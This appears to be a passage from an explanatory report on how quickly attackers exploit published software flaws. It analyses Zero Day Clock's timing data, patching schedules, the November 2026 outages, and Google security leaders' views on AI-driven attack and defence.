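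Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* says the site includes only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5 percent of published flaws. For each one, the site counts the days from its publication in the US government's vulnerability database to the first recorded sign of exploitation. It groups the flaws by the year in their official identification number, removes the longest and shortest 5 percent of the times, and averages the rest. The table gives the results as of May 2026.

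| Year | Exploited flaws | Average days | Median days | Exploited by the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 359 | 487 | 231 | 23% |
| 2022 | 450 | 263 | 68 | 34% |
| 2023 | 505 | 127 | 5.3 | 42% |
| 2024 | 620 | 53 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 21 | 0 | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 2.4 | 0 | 68% |

The 2026 and 2020 averages are not comparable. If attackers first exploit a flaw 487 days after its publication on January 1, 2026, it will enter the figures in May 2027. Until then, the 2026 average can include only flaws that attackers exploited quickly. A fairer comparison would count only the 2020 flaws that attackers exploited within the same number of months of publication.

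The 2026 figure also rests on very few cases. Of the 44 flaws, attackers had already exploited about 30 by the day of publication, so defenders had any time to respond to only about 14. By August the average had fallen to minus 23 hours, according to StackHawk (2026), a security company. The average is negative because zero-days, some of which attackers had used for weeks before publication, outweighed the other cases. It doesn't mean attackers had become faster at studying patches.

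The 2020 average may also be too high because the US government began its list of exploited flaws only in November 2021. If attackers exploited a flaw the day after its publication in July 2020, but the first record of the attack is the flaw's entry on that list, the clock shows a delay of 16 months instead of one day. The site uses another database to find earlier dates, which probably corrects some of these errors but not all.

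Jericho, who works on a commercial vulnerability database, thinks the chart mostly reflects skewed data. He points out that the government database often publishes a flaw later than the software's maker does. Suppose the maker announces a flaw on the 1st, attackers exploit it on the 5th and the database lists it on the 10th. The clock would count a zero-day, although customers had four days to act. For 2024, the site showed 320 zero-days, while Jericho's database listed 89.

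Zero Day Clock may also date the first attacks on some flaws too late. It warns that it misses exploits that governments and others keep secret.

The trend is probably real even if the endpoints are unreliable. The median had fallen to about five days for flaws from 2023, and late cases have had years to appear. This also means most of the fall happened before AI could do much hacking by itself, so AI cannot be the main cause. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) nevertheless found that by September AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

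The number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation also rose, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, according to Rapid7 (2026), another security company. Organizations therefore have more urgent patches to install and less time to install each one.

### How many computers are still exposed

Even if 1.6 days is a poor estimate of the average, some attackers certainly move that fast. To see what this means for defenders, suppose that a patch comes out and administrators install it on half of the remaining computers every h days. After t days, the share still exposed is:

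share exposed = (1/2)^(t / h)

If h is 14 days, the share after 1.6 days is (1/2)^(1.6 / 14), or about 92 percent. If h is one day, it is about 33 percent. The last column of the table covers a common case in which administrators test the patch for five days and then install it on half of the remaining computers each day.

| Days since the patch | Half every 14 days | Half every day | Five days of testing, then half every day |
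|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 82% | 6% | 100% |
| 7 | 71% | 0.8% | 25% |
| 30 | 23% | Almost none | Almost none |

The difference between the first two schedules would have been enormous on the fourth day, when the PaperCut campaign was under way. Five days of testing would have removed the advantage of fast installation against that campaign, but after a week the schedule with testing is still much safer than the slow one.

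Not every exposed computer gets hacked. The first attack may hit a single victim, and attackers may ignore most of the rest. But automated tools like exploit_agent could shorten the time between the first attack and a mass attack, which would make the share of computers that are exposed matter more.

Many attacks also come later than 1.6 days. StackHawk cites an analysis by Google's threat intelligence team in which attackers exploited 12 percent of already disclosed flaws within a day of the patch, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. These must be shares of the flaws that attackers exploited at all, since they never exploit most flaws. If the shares still hold, attackers first exploit 71 percent of these flaws more than a week after the patch. Administrators who patched half of their remaining computers every day would have fewer than 1 percent left after a week. Faster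 patching is therefore worthwhile even though it cannot beat the fastest attackers.

The formula is too optimistic in assuming that every computer eventually gets the patch. If 10 percent never get it, the exposed share cannot fall below 10 percent, however quickly the others do. Out of 100,000 computers, an attacker with an old exploit could still attack 10,000.

### Why installation takes so long

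Testing is often the first delay. A company may run hundreds of programs that depend on one another, and a patch for one can break another. A bank patching its database software, for example, first wants to know that its payments will still go through. In *The Offense-Defense Balance*, a TechnologIST Talks podcast recorded in 2024, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that companies could no longer set aside a large part of their workforce just to test and install patches. She also said that security teams had been struggling to keep up for five to ten years, so AI did not create the problem.

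Old equipment is harder to patch. A factory may depend on a machine whose control software runs only on an operating system that no longer gets patches. Even if a patch exists, installing it may mean stopping production. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade aging systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them. The factory can reduce the danger by disconnecting the machine from the internet, but replacing it could cost far more than any patch.

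Some software has no maintainer. An AI tool could find a flaw in an abandoned open-source program and write a good patch, but nobody would be there to release it. If the program is also part of a commercial product, such as an office printer, the printer's maker has to notice the flaw, add the patch to its own software and send out an update, which the printer's owner then has to install. If each of these four steps takes two weeks, the printer is fixed eight weeks after the patch was written.

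Small organizations may not know that they need a patch. A dentist's office can let its laptops update automatically, but probably has nobody who checks the software on its router. It may learn of a flaw only when something goes wrong.

Organizations that can't install every patch at once have to choose which to install first. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes its list of exploited flaws partly to help them decide. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also names criteria such as whether attackers can automate an attack, how much damage it could do and whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed. Choosing well would save a lot of work, because if 1.5 percent of the 10,740 flaws disclosed each month are ever exploited, only about 160 a month would be urgent worldwide. But nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws will be exploited, and AI could raise the share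 by making it practical to write exploits for flaws that attackers used to ignore.

### The outages of November 2026

Rushing patches also carries risks. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a series of failures in November. Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed on November 11. On November 13, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had delays in its banking transactions on November 16. The next day, Apple and Marriott had problems with online services, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network it uses for classified information.

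The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patching for the NSA's outage. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and an alert in October had prompted organizations to patch them urgently. Clayton told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected afterward, and added, "That is what has happened at the NSA today." The NSA said only that the network went down "during scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, since maintenance normally includes installing patches, but the NSA's statement does not confirm Clayton's explanation.

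The NSA's outage is the only one of these that anyone in authority has tied to flaws found with AI, so the others are weaker evidence about the race against AI. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It said AI did not cause the failure, but did not say whether the fix concerned security.

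More such failures are likely. *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026) quotes Clayton as saying, "We are going to have glitches, gaps, interruptions in service." Former security officials similarly warn in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime if people are not careful. In the same week as the NSA outage, CISA urged organizations to install another patch, for a flaw that the startup Calif had found in the programming language Java with help from AI.

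An organization can still be right to risk an outage by installing a patch untested. In an invented example, an untested patch has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage that would cost a company $500,000, so installing it immediately has an expected cost of $10,000. If waiting two weeks brings a 0.1 percent chance of a $5 million breach, the expected cost of waiting is $5,000, and the company should test the patch first. If AI raises the chance of a breach during those two weeks to 1 percent, the expected cost of waiting rises to $50,000, and the company should install the patch at once. Some outages may therefore follow from sensible decisions, though they can still do serious harm, as when a hospital's computers stop working.

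### Three views from Google on who will win

Adkins asks whether attackers or defenders will find vulnerabilities faster, and how quickly defenders can fix them. She expects the winner to be "who runs faster at the software vulnerability problem". She predicts a difficult couple of years, but hopes that in the long run developers will catch most flaws before they release their software, since studies she has seen suggest that most published flaws are fairly recent. Catching flaws before release would leave fewer patches to install.

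Joyce told Congress that she was particularly worried about "a deluge of vulnerabilities" that may give attackers the initiative in the short term. She also worried that AI agents would let attackers exploit slow patching and tired security teams cheaply and on a large scale. She added that attackers had already used weaker models, with a good harness, to find flaws.

Hultquist has called for agentic defense, meaning AI agents that respond to attacks as fast as an attacker's agents can carry them out. GTIG made the case at greater length in an opinion article for The Cipher Brief. *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses* argues that defenders will need AI both to find flaws before attackers do and to handle large numbers of automated intrusions. It also describes malware that used AI programs already installed on its victims' computers. None of the security products on VirusTotal,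 Google's file-checking service, flagged the malware, but VirusTotal's own language model classified it as a severe threat. The result is encouraging, but one success does not show how often the model misses malware or raises false alarms.

All three work for Google, which sells defensive AI. But Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, reaches a similar conclusion. He told O'Brien that AI should make people safer from routine cyberattacks in the long term, but that the world might be more dangerous during a transition that could take years, because there is so much old code to repair.

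### Whether automatic patching is enough

Automatic patching is the most direct answer to Adkins's question. A program that installs its own updates doesn't wait for an administrator to read a notice and find time to act on it. For ordinary laptops, phones and cloud services, this could cut the time it takes to patch half of the computers from weeks to a day or less.

Adkins acknowledged that people had become nervous about automatic updates after 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a huge outage. She thinks they can be done safely, for example with automatic rollback, which restores the old version if the new one fails. A maker can also send an update to a few customers first, so that an obvious defect affects only those few. All customers can still have the update within 12 hours if it goes to 1 percent at first, to 10 percent after six hours, and to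 everyone after another six.

This would not have caught Microsoft's defect, which caused the outage months after the company had started installing the fix. Any short trial can miss defects that appear only under unusual conditions. The best protection against them is fast recovery. In her statement for Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, Adkins says Google taught her that "any machine should be rebuildable in hours". A company that can do this can install patches sooner, because recovering from a bad one would take an afternoon instead of a week.

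The deluge that Joyce fears makes automatic patching more necessary but also riskier. If one patch in 1,000 causes an outage, a company that installs 50 patches a month can expect one outage about every 20 months. At 500 patches a month, it can expect one every two months. To keep outages as rare as before, each patch would have to be ten times less likely to cause one. Many of the AI-written patches tested stopped a crash without repairing the underlying flaw, so there is little reason to expect such an improvement soon. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, also told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI was not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

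Besides patching, Joyce recommends that organizations find out which of their systems an outsider can reach and then reduce that number. This can be as effective as patching much faster. For example, if a company patches half of its remaining unpatched computers every 14 days and also makes half of all its computers unreachable, 46 percent are still exposed after 1.6 days. With patching alone, it would have to patch half of the remaining computers every 1.4 days to get the same result. Cutting off outside access also protects old factory machines that will never get a patch, if they don't need an internet connection.

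Adkins then wants agents such as CodeMender to write, test and apply patches without waiting for people, which she says "effectively eliminates the human bottleneck". This goes further than the practice Google has described, in which patches still go to a human reviewer. Even without that review, a hospital would have to decide whether to let an outside company's agent change the software on its equipment. Adkins expects "relatively self healing" systems by 2050. She thinks the technology will be ready sooner, but that companies, regulators and auditors will need time to get comfortable with it.

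Hultquist's approach could stop some zero-day attacks that automatic patching cannot. Joyce notes that tools that check code before release cannot block an attack already under way. An agent watching a network could notice a web server suddenly copying the customer database and disconnect the server, even if nobody yet knows which flaw the attacker used. Attackers' agents may also be easier to spot than a careful human intruder. GTIG found that such tools leave a noisy trail when they run without restrictions, though it added that this was true "for now". The defender's agent could still disconnect a healthy server by mistake.

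### Attacks that no patch stops

Some attackers do not need a software flaw. An employee may read out a login code to a caller they believe works for the IT department. Adkins said in 2024 that she had not seen attackers use AI in a novel way, largely because familiar methods, such as phishing and using faked voices or video to fool a help desk, "work really well".

Patches also don't stop attackers who use stolen passwords and access tokens. The attacker who used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours began with access to an organization's cloud account. Updating the organization's software would not have revoked that access. Defenders have to notice the theft and cancel the credentials, or limit in advance what each account can do. Joyce says real attacks often exploit combinations of settings, permissions and identities, which a list of software flaws does not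 show.

Exploits still start more of the intrusions Google observes than any other method, according to Joyce, so faster patching would address a large part of the problem. But if faster patching worked, some attackers would probably switch to deception, which AI also helps them with.

Automatic updates can deliver an attack. UNC6780, the criminal group that hides malware in popular open-source software, relies on people installing the altered version. A company that installs every update within an hour would be among the group's first victims. If it waited two days, someone else might discover the malware first, but in the meantime the company would be exposed to anyone who had used a genuine patch to work out an exploit. It can make quick updates safer by checking that each one comes from the software's maker, but the check fails if the attacker has taken over the maker's account.
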